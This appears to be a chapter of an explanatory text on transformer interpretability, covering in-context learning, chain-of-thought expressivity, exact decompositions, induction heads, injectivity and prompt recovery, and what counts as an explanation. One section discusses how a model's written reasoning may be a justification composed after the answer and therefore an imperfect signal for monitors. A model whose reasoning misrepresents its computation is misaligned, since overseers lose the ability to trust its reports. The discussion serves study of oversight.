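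This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer of this kind on random regression problems, and the trained weights matched their construction, up to rescalings that don't affect the output. They conjectured that in-context learning in language models works through similar mechanisms, though they expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

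Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that generalizing from these small models to language models is unjustified. The small models trained only on sequences of regression examples, while language models train on ordinary text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product. The hand-built weights are also far sparser than those of a real language model. Scaled up to the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, the query and key matrices in the construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros.

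Another of their objections is that the order of the examples makes no difference to standard gradient descent, which averages over all of them, whereas shuffling the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer. This argument alone does not rule out online gradient descent, which takes the examples one at a time. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the construction becomes online gradient descent when each position can see only earlier text, and with a constant step size it may never settle on the best solution. Shen and colleagues have more direct evidence from LLaMA-7B. Giving it examples in the prompt changed its output probabilities differently than fine-tuning it on the same examples did.

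Even models trained specifically for regression may not be running the textbook algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained for in-context least-squares regression failed when the prompts came from a different distribution, although a real least-squares procedure would still have worked.

The main rival account, which *Context Collapse* (2026) attributes to Xie and colleagues, is that the examples help a model infer which task it faces, and the model then uses abilities it acquired in training. Dherin and colleagues review evidence on both sides. Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones often did little harm, which makes sense if the examples mainly identify the task. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models pick up switched labels from the prompt, which is harder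 to explain if the model is only recognizing the task.

Gradient descent therefore explains some very small models well, but it is still an open hypothesis for large ones. Models may well use different mechanisms for different tasks, including induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

### What a model gains by writing before it answers

Within one forward pass, a model with 96 layers performs 96 rounds of attention and MLP, however hard the question is. A longer prompt adds work to each round, which processes all the tokens in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds.

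Some problems seem to need many steps in sequence. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, and the prompt lists a long series of swaps. To name the right cup immediately, the model has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of rounds. If it can write before answering, it can note the ball's position after each swap, using only the previous note and the next swap. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and it serves as working memory because the loop feeds it back into the model.

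Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds in theory. They ask which problems some transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve for inputs of every length n, depending on how many intermediate tokens it may write:

| Intermediate tokens | Problems that a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits of fixed depth with a moderate number of gates |
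| Proportional to log n | At most those that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All those that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly those in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cup problem belongs to the third row because a machine with five states can track the ball. A chain of thought with only a logarithmic number of tokens adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem that it would help solve.

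Their proof treats the transformer as a processor for a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. At each step the transformer writes a token that records what the machine did, including any change to its tape. To find the current contents of a cell on the tape, attention looks back through these tokens for the last change there. In this way t tokens can simulate t steps of the machine. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in time of roughly n² + t², because each position has to look back at all the earlier ones. If TIME(t) stands for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that a transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens, then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

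TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(n² + t²)

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes results showing that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens.

These theorems assume that the precision of the arithmetic grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. The results about what transformers can do also assume an idealised attention that gives equal weight to some positions and none to the others, a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these three changes. But the claim that a transformer cannot solve the cup problem without writing depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Some of these assumptions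 may matter less than they seem to. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues, who found that a chain of thought also allows transformers with finite precision to solve inherently serial problems.

Two other caveats matter more for real models. First, "can solve" means that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Second, the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while every real model has a maximum input length. A model with enough layers could give the right answer for a list of 20 swaps without writing out intermediate steps. The theorems do not predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

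The loop creates a separate problem for explaining a model. A perfect explanation of one forward pass would show why the model gave certain probabilities to the next token, given the text so far. But by the end of a 10,000-token reply, most of that text came from earlier passes, which the explanation would not cover. To explain the final answer, a researcher would also need to know which earlier tokens mattered, why the model wrote them, and where random sampling changed the course of the text. Similarly, understanding every instruction of a processor doesn't explain what a program does, since the same instructions can run a spreadsheet or a chess program.

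### How far the written reasoning records the computation

The full text of a conversation, including any reasoning that the product hides from users, is in one sense a complete record, because anyone with the weights can use it to recompute the activations, apart from rounding differences.

The written reasoning may not fully explain how the model reached its answer. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while the small decoder described above stores 6,144 numbers in the cache for each token. Later positions can draw on all of these numbers, which may contain a partial result that the model never wrote out, or an answer that it reached before writing the first step of its argument.

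Merrill and Sabharwal's results help show when the written steps are likely to matter. A model that reliably solves a problem too serial for a single pass must have used the text to carry some intermediate results. When a single pass is enough, the model doesn't need the written steps to compute the answer, and they could be a justification written afterward. Someone monitoring a model therefore has better reason to trust that its written reasoning contributes to the answer on a long calculation than on a quick judgement, such as whether a job applicant seems suitable.

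Even when a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, those steps may not mean what they appear to mean. In the proof, the tokens encode the moves of a machine, and the construction would work equally well if each code were an English word on some other subject. The architecture doesn't require readable reasoning, but ordinary training on human text makes it more likely, since a model that has learned from worked solutions will tend to write similar ones.

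Researchers can test whether a written step affected the answer by editing it. If someone changes "the ball is under cup 3" to "cup 4" and lets the model continue, the final answer should change to match. If it stays the same, the model probably did not rely on that sentence, or it corrected the error later. This test cannot reveal an influence that the written steps never mention, such as a hint elsewhere in the prompt. To find that, researchers have to remove the hint and see whether the answer changes.

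### When "fixed" needs care

Some systems do change their weights during use. Dherin and colleagues tried a simple version of this, called a "thought patch". They computed the temporary weight change for up to 100 different queries that followed the same context, then found the single matrix that best approximated the effects of all these changes. In a one-layer model trained on regression, the patched weights came close to reproducing the effect of the context, even for queries outside the original set. Unlike the implicit update, this patch changes the stored weights and remains after the prompt is removed.

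A system could also keep training on its users' conversations. Each update would produce a new function, so the same question asked a day later might go to a different function. The whole system would still follow fixed rules, but the weights would be part of its changing state. To reproduce an old answer, an investigator would need the weights from that moment, or the original weights and a log of every update up to then.

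Memory features usually don't change the model's weights. The software saves notes from earlier conversations, retrieves those that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use a user's name in a new conversation because the name is in its input, as it was in the earlier one.

Agents, systems that use a model to take actions, have a much larger state. Hydari and Iqbal describe it as the user's goal, the conversation so far, the retrieved notes, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. In each round, the software turns part of this state into a prompt, and the model generates text. The software interprets the text as an action, such as looking up an order, and adds the result to the state for the next round.

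The model can be identical in every round while the agent behaves differently. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-service agent that handles a refund dispute. Suppose two customers send it the same message, and only one gets a refund. Even with greedy decoding and no rounding differences, this may happen because a database entry changed between the two requests, or because the software retrieved a policy document for one customer and not for the other. Fixing the random seed would not control either. To trace the decision, the company would need to have saved the exact prompt for each call and everything the tools returned.

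## How can the computation be taken apart without approximation?

A forward pass is mostly addition and matrix multiplication, which researchers can regroup using ordinary algebra without changing the result. Elhage and colleagues used this to split transformers into parts that sum to the original output, apart from rounding error. They worked mainly on models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs, but their first step applies to transformers of any size.

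### The final vector as a sum

Because heads and MLPs change the residual stream only by adding to it, the vector at the last position after the last layer is

x = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. With the embedding, the total is 157 terms, not counting biases (fixed vectors that some layers also add).

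The heads in an attention layer work independently of each other, though the usual formula obscures this. Vaswani and colleagues join the averages from all the heads in a layer end to end, then multiply the resulting long vector by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one for each head, multiplying each head's average by its block, and adding the products gives the same result. The joined version is used because it runs faster.

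An MLP's output can be split further. Its first matrix and non-linear function produce one number for each of its neurons. Its second matrix multiplies each number by a fixed vector and adds up the results. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in every layer, so splitting its MLPs this way increases the number of terms from 157 to 37,009.

The split holds for every input, but computing the terms requires running the model. Each head or MLP takes its input from the residual stream, which includes the outputs of earlier components, so a term near the end may depend on most of those before it.

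### From the sum to a logit

A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised final vector with that token's learned vector, u. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each of the 157 terms would contribute separately to the logit if the final vector were not normalised first.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed operation that can merge with the neighbouring weights. The division is harder to handle because the divisor depends on all the terms together. They treat it as a reweighting of the terms that varies from input to input. In any single run, the divisor is one known number, s. With s held at that value, a term c contributes (u·c)/s to the logit.

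Consider a toy model in which each vector has two entries. Like many recent models, it normalizes a vector without subtracting the mean. It only divides by s, the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry. The embedding is (1, 2), a single head adds (5, 0) and an MLP adds (1, −1), so the final vector is (7, 1). The squares of its entries average 25, so s is 5. The learned vector is (2, 1) for *red* and (0, 5) for *blue*.

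| Term | Vector | Contribution to *red* | Contribution to *blue* | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Head | (5, 0) | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| MLP | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |

The last column is the most useful because only gaps between logits affect the probabilities. The embedding alone favours *blue*, but the head and the MLP together outweigh it.

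These figures describe the run that took place, and they can mislead anyone who wants to know what would happen without the head. Removing the head's output leaves (2, 1), which has a root mean square of about 1.58, and both logits become 3.16. The table would put both at 1.0 because it keeps the divisor at 5, so it predicts the tie correctly but gets the values wrong. Removing the head slightly raises the logit of *red*, even though the head contributed 2.0 to it.

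A real model would probably change in another way too. If the MLP came after the head, it would receive a different vector and might no longer add (1, −1). The table lists only a component's direct contributions, not its effects through later components. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier components wrote by adding its negative, so a large contribution may have an equally large one of the opposite sign further down the list.

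### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. Writing xᵢ for the residual vector at the current position and xⱼ for the one at an earlier position, the head's score for the pair is

(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

before the usual division and softmax. If Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position j then gets, the head adds

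Aᵢ₁ (W_O W_V) x₁ + Aᵢ₂ (W_O W_V) x₂ + …

to the stream at position i. The four matrices thus take part only as two products. The query-key circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends. The output-value circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. Keys, queries and values are only intermediate results, and a head could have quite different ones and still compute the same thing. (In many newer models, a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions sits inside the query-key product, so there is one such product for each distance.)

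In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the residual vectors that enter each head are just embeddings. Multiplying the embedding matrix into the head's query-key and output-value circuits, and the final matrix of token vectors into the output-value circuit, gives two tables. The first shows how strongly each possible current token attends to each possible earlier token. The second shows how much each earlier token, if the head attends to it, raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

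Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries and found that most of the heads were copying. In one model, 10 of 12 heads raised the logit of whatever token they attended to, but attended only to tokens that could plausibly come next. The tables also account for some odd mistakes. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key table links *in* and *at* to an earlier *keep*, and its output-value table links *keep* to *mind* and *bay*. The output-value table doesn't depend on the current word, so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Mistakes of this kind were common in their one-layer models, and the cause would be hard to guess from the text alone.

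### Multiplying out the paths

The outputs of later heads are built partly from the outputs of earlier ones. In a model without MLPs, the sum can therefore be split further, down to the embeddings, as long as the attention patterns stay fixed. The researcher runs the model once, records each head's attention pattern and the normalisation divisors, and treats them as constants, so that every remaining step is linear.

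Let X be the embeddings at all positions, with one row per position. A head turns X into AXW, where A is its recorded attention pattern and W its output-value product (transposed, because the vectors are now rows). With one head in each of two layers, the stream after the first layer is

X + A₁XW₁

The second layer takes this and adds A₂(X + A₁XW₁)W₂, so the final result is

X + A₁XW₁ + A₂XW₂ + A₂A₁XW₁W₂

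Each of the four terms is a path from the embedding to the output. The first goes through no head, the next two go through one head each, and the last goes through both. In a model with H heads per layer, a path can go through any one of the heads in each layer or bypass them all, so L layers give (1 + H)^L paths. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13^12 paths, or about 2.3 × 10^13, which is too many for a person to examine one by one.

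Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived the same sum and counted the paths by length, meaning the number of heads a path passes through. The number of paths of length l is the number of ways to choose l of the L layers, times H^l. In the example, there is one path of length 0, 144 of length 1 and 9,504 of length 2. More than three quarters of all paths go through at least 11 heads. Only the left-hand product, of attention patterns, depends on the text, since the right-hand product consists of fixed weights.

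The last term in the two-layer sum behaves like a separate attention head with the pattern A₂A₁, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both original heads attend to the previous position, the virtual head attends two positions back. The researchers often saw heads that attend one position back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already cover that case.

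Most of the trillions of paths may hardly matter. Dong and colleagues proved that in a network of attention layers with no bypasses or MLPs, the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector extremely fast as layers are added, if the weights are small enough. They infer from this that long paths carry little information that distinguishes positions, and that a network with bypasses depends mainly on its short paths.

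Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length contribute to a two-layer model's predictions, without listing the paths. They ran the model with its recorded attention patterns and saved each head's output, but put zeros into the stream instead, so only the direct path reached the logits. In the next run they inserted the saved outputs, which added the paths through one head. Another round added the paths through two. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the combined contribution of the added paths. Paths through two heads improved this model's predictions only slightly. This may not hold for larger models, which have far more such paths.

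### Why MLPs stop the expansion

The expansion relies on linearity, which means that applying a function to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. An MLP's non-linear step doesn't have this property. Suppose a neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, and that one head contributes 3 to its input and another contributes −2. The neuron receives 1 and outputs 1. Processed separately, the two contributions would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The actual output depends on both heads together, and algebra doesn't give a single correct way to divide it between them.

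A researcher can still trace what happens along every route through a full transformer, including its MLPs, but the output is no longer the sum of what the routes would produce separately.

Two parts of the method still work for MLP neurons. The input to a neuron's non-linear step is a linear function of the stream, so it splits exactly among the components that wrote to the stream earlier. In the last layer, a neuron's direct effect on each logit is its activation times a fixed number, if the final divisor is held fixed. To connect these two parts, a researcher needs some account of what each neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues had little success finding one and suspected superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. This gap is large because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Many heads also exchange information with MLPs, so attention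 alone can account for less than the remaining third.

### The induction head

If the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's logit. For example, after "Mr Dursley … Mr", it raises the logit of "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small attention-only models, and the two circuits explain how they work.

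A single layer can't do it. To find the right place, the head needs a key that depends on the token *before* each position. In the first layer, a key depends only on the token at its own position (and perhaps on the position's number), so the key for "Dursley" contains no information about the "Mr" before it.

Two layers can. Let the text be "blue red green blue", after a special start token of the kind that many models use. The first layer has a head that always attends to the previous position and copies the token there into a part of the residual stream that nothing else uses. After that layer, each position holds two pieces of information:

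| Position | Its own token | Copied from the previous position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start |
| 1 | *blue* | start |
| 2 | *red* | *blue* |
| 3 | *green* | *red* |
| 4 | *blue* | *green* |

The second layer contains the induction head. At position 4, the head forms its query from the token there, *blue*. It forms its keys from the last column, and only the key at position 2 matches the query. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, softmax gives position 2 a share of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97 per cent.

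The output-value circuit copies the attended token, *red*, into the logits. If copying with full attention adds 4 to a token's logit, *red* gets about 3.9, while *blue* and *green* get less than 0.1 each. If nothing else contributes to the logits and the three colours are the only options, the probability of *red* is about 96 per cent.

In the algebra, this algorithm takes the form of one term. The stream that enters the second layer is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of the first-layer heads. Since a score is a dot product, it splits into pairs, with one part from the query side and one from the key side. With 12 heads in the first layer, there are 13 × 13 = 169 pairs. The induction head depends mainly on the pair that has the plain embedding on the query side and the previous-token head on the key side. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output goes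 into another's keys. (The split is exact for the scores, but not for the attention shares, since softmax is not linear.)

If this account is right, the matrix for that pair should give high scores when the two tokens are the same, and the output-value matrix should raise the logit of the token it copies. Each matrix has tens of thousands of rows, so the researchers summarised them by their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix M maps some combination of tokens v to a positive multiple of itself (Mv = λv with λ > 0), which is roughly what matching and copying require. For every induction head, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers had picked out these heads because their keys drew heavily on an earlier head, which would not in itself make the eigenvalues positive. They concede that the measure is imperfect, since a matrix with only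 positive eigenvalues can still lower some token's own logit.

A second test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so ordinary statistics about which words follow which were useless. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous repetition.

The model does slightly more than the minimal algorithm. After publication, the researchers found a bug in the software that measured how strongly heads feed into each other. The corrected figures still show the link to the previous-token head, but they also show that two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

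The example also shows that freezing the attention patterns hides part of the mechanism. Nearly all of the direct contribution to the logit of *red* comes from the induction head. The previous-token head contributes almost nothing directly, although the induction head would attend to the wrong place without it. The previous-token head's influence is entirely through the induction head's attention pattern, which the path expansion takes as given. Explaining the mechanism therefore requires expanding the attention scores as well as the logits.

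Together, the two heads form a small circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. Large models with MLPs also have induction heads, built from the same kind of link. Five years later, Barez and colleagues used them as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

### One linear map for each input

If more of the computation is held fixed, the decomposition can also include the MLPs. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for several families of open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3.

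The trick depends on the non-linear functions in these models. Swish, a common one, is x times a gate, where the gate is a smooth function of x between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the gate is about 0.88, so the output is 1.76. If the gate stays at 0.88, what remains is the linear function 0.88x, and it gives the same output at 2. Golden fixes the gates in every MLP in this manner, along with the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. The layers in these models mostly have no biases, so the whole network reduces to

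y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here x₀ to xₖ are the embeddings of the input tokens, y is the final vector, and there is one matrix J for each token. The total matched the ordinary output with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit.

The equation is less of a simplification than it looks, because its matrices hold only for the text that produced them. At x = −2, the frozen function 0.88x gives −1.76, whereas Swish gives −0.24. The word "locally" in the title may mislead a mathematician, because the map need not be accurate even for nearby inputs. Golden notes that the matrices change greatly a short distance away. Every new text requires a new run of the full model and a new set of matrices. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. "The bridge out of Marin is the" has eight tokens, including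 the start token, so accounting for a single prediction takes 75 million numbers.

Exactness at one input is also easy to achieve. For any non-zero vector x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² turns x into y, and a person can write it down without knowing anything about the network. Dherin and colleagues used a matrix of the same form to absorb a context into the weights. There is more reason to think Golden's matrices are informative, because they come from the model's own weights and the gates it computed, but they still depend on a choice of what to freeze. Llama's MLPs multiply a Swish output by a second linear function of the same input. Golden freezes the Swish output and lets the other factor vary. Freezing the second factor and Swish's gate instead would give different matrices and the same prediction.

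Golden found that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does. For the sentence about Marin, which lies across the Golden Gate from San Francisco, the tokens nearest to the strongest directions included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". Directions from the early layers were unintelligible. In a pilot test, he took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed its output into runs on other prompts, and the models began to mention the bridge. This suggests the matrix captures something that applies beyond the input it was computed for, though he reports only three examples.

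### Different prompts, different vectors

Another exact result concerns what the final vector preserves. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last position (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, 2025). A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

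The result is surprising because several of the model's components are not injective. For example, dividing by the root mean square turns (1, 3) and (2, 6) into the same vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accordingly describes transformers as non-invertible in the strict sense, and as invertible only when the inputs are restricted to actual tokens. If arbitrary vectors could enter the network, some would produce the same output, but the theorem covers only the finite set of starting points that prompts supply.

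The proof concerns the weights for which two fixed prompts have the same final vector. In a model with only two weights, the vectors might coincide only when the first weight is exactly twice the second. Those settings form a line in the plane of all possible settings, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on a given line. Real transformers work similarly if all their components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that exponentials and polynomials have. The difference between the two final vectors is then either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume.

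To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which they construct by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights pass the embedding through. If they differ only earlier, one head attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies it. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to the length limit, so the settings that fail to separate at least one pair still have zero volume in total.

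With probability one, any finite number of training steps leaves randomly initialized weights at a setting that avoids collisions. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of weight settings, but it provably can't flatten the region into a set with no volume, except in cases that have probability zero.

The theorem's assumptions exclude some common practices. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), which extends the theorem to every layer, lists clipping of weights or gradients and low-precision training among the cases the proof does not cover. The proof also does not cover the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, used in the 2017 transformer, because that function has a corner.

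A larger caveat is that the theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic. On a computer, a final vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible 4,200-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues searched for such a pair by comparing the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models. They found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. Storing the weights in 4 bits didn't produce any either. Von Strauss found a few collisions when he rounded the activations, rather than the weights, to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits.

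Injectivity makes it possible to recover a prompt from the activations. SipIt, a method by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this using the vectors at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. This takes at most one trial per vocabulary item at each position, and a search guided by gradients usually needs far fewer. SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2, in an average of 28 seconds each. Anyone who stores these vectors is therefore in effect storing the user's text. The last vector alone should also be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to recover a prompt from it.

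They also argue that injectivity gives research on model internals "a sound foundation", since a failed search for some piece of information can no longer mean that the information is absent. That is true, but it also makes a successful search weaker evidence that the model uses the information. If the final vector identifies the whole prompt, it contains the prompt's third letter and the number of commas, whether or not the model uses them. A scheme that gave every possible prompt its own serial number would be injective too. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that researchers should be careful about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

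### Which inputs each result covers

All of these results are exact, but they are exact about different things. The number of terms below is for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads:

| Result | What it holds fixed | Inputs it covers | Terms it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final vector as a sum | Nothing | All, but each needs a new run | 157 |
| Contributions to a logit | The final divisor | One | 157 for each logit |
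| Query-key and output-value circuits | Nothing | All | Two matrices for each of 144 heads |
| Path expansion (no MLPs) | Attention patterns and divisors | One, though the weight products serve for all | About 2.3 × 10^13 |
| Golden's linear map | Attention patterns, divisors and MLP gates | One | One matrix for each input token |
| Injectivity | Nothing, but it assumes exact arithmetic and smooth components | All prompts up to the length limit, for almost all weights | None, since it splits nothing |

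An identity that holds for one input doesn't necessarily predict the model's output on another. A researcher could run a two-layer model on "blue red green blue", list every term's exact contribution to the logit of *red*, and still not know what the model would do with "green blue red green". The induction account predicts *blue* because it rests on products of weights that are the same for both texts. But it also assumes that one of the 169 pairs is the important one and that most of the others can be neglected. The algebra doesn't show this, so Elhage and colleagues had to test the account on random sequences.

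## Why is a complete record of the arithmetic not yet an explanation?

A computer can completely record how a transformer produced any output by listing the input, the weights, and the result of each multiplication and addition in order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the function f, applied to the input x, gives the output y. But they consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

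A complete record of the arithmetic is certainly not concise. Mistral Small 4 uses about 6 billion weights for each token, nearly all of them in multiplications. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 190 years to check the arithmetic for a single token.

The argument that such a record is not an explanation runs as follows:

1. We know every weight and every operation of a trained transformer.
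2. An explanation must let a person predict new cases, answer what-if questions, or generalise from some cases to others.
3. The full record does not let a person do any of these things.
4. Therefore the full record is not an explanation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs some qualification.

### Having access to every weight

Developers know the weights of their own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but customers of a company that keeps its weights private do not.

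People who have a model's weights are in a better position than most scientists, because they can record any activation, change it and run the model again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

"Know" here means only that they can look up any number. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements relevant to knowing how it reaches its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limitations. A forward pass is opaque in this sense even though every number is available, because nobody can work through 190 years of arithmetic per token. The weights may not even be the relevant elements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect these to be features, which researchers have to propose and then test for, much as physicists did with subatomic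 particles.

### What an explanation should make possible

Explanations answer why-questions, and a good one makes its subject less surprising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect this with compression. For example, one equation and a starting position can reproduce a thousand measurements of a pendulum's position and predict the next one. Purely random data has no regularities, so it has no explanation of this kind.

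Proof alone doesn't provide understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The trace of a forward pass shows every step of the computation, but most readers would still finish it certain that f(x) = y and unable to say why.

Researchers who study the internals of networks usually want a mechanistic explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) follow the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. Knowing the mechanism helps people change the phenomenon.

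In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often locate a component that affects a behaviour but leave open what the component does. One group of studies traced the recall of facts to the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but Hase and colleagues later showed that knowing this location did not ensure that an edit there would change the fact as intended. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood the circuits' functions better only after proposing specific steps that the brain might carry out.

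David Marr, who worked on human vision, distinguished three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information. The induction head illustrates all three:

| Level | Question | Answer for an induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the goal, and why? | To predict repetitions, because text often repeats itself |
| Algorithmic | Which steps and representations achieve it? | Find what followed the current token last time, and raise that token's logit |
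| Implementation | How does the hardware carry out the steps? | Multiply certain matrices on a GPU |

The full record covers everything at the implementation level and nothing at the other two.

One objection is that an explanation of an event consists of its actual causes, whether or not anybody can grasp them, so it does not have to be useful to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree. They consider a mechanistic explanation valid if it concerns the model itself, refers to real entities, gives an unbroken causal chain and could turn out to be false. A trace of the arithmetic appears to meet all four conditions, so by their standard it would be a valid explanation but a bad one. This makes the argument's conclusion too strong as worded. The disagreement is mostly about the word "explanation", though, because both sides want something the trace doesn't provide.

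### Can a person use the record?

Anyone with the weights and a computer can predict the output for a new text by running the model on it, and can answer a what-if question by changing an activation and running the model again. The record is therefore useless for these purposes only to someone who doesn't run the model.

That restriction is reasonable, because the explanation is supposed to predict the result of running the model. Each run shows what the model does in one case, so runs alone cannot show what it does in general.

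Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) describes a stricter standard called simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can use its weights to work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. A linear formula with three inputs passes this test. One with a million inputs fails because it has too many steps, even though each step is just as simple.

Someone might reply that the weights *are* the explanation, and that readers just can't follow it. A mind with a large enough memory might understand a transformer just by looking at its weights, as a musician can hear a tune by reading the score.

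Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and on what the reader wants to do with it. An engineer who wants to suppress one behaviour can manage with a rougher explanation than a regulator who wants a guarantee.

A complete record of a trained transformer's arithmetic is not yet an explanation, because a transformer with random weights has a record that is just as complete. If the record were enough, we would already know why only the trained model can answer questions. A superhuman reader who could predict from the weights how a model would handle new text would have noticed regularities in them. The explanation would be a statement of those regularities, with the weights as evidence for it.

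Blaming the reader also doesn't explain why the same person can be baffled by one complete description of a system, such as a computer chip, but easily use another complete description of it.

### A microprocessor as a test case

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. A simulator based on this map gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

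They also knew what a satisfying explanation of the chip looks like, since computer science students learn it. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. One instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which are small internal stores. The adding circuit is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The top level of this explanation doesn't mention individual transistors.

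Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal and analysed the chip as it started each of them:

| Analysis | Result | What they knew about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some games | No transistor is specialised for a game |
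| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong relationship | The five examples they show have no direct role in setting brightness |
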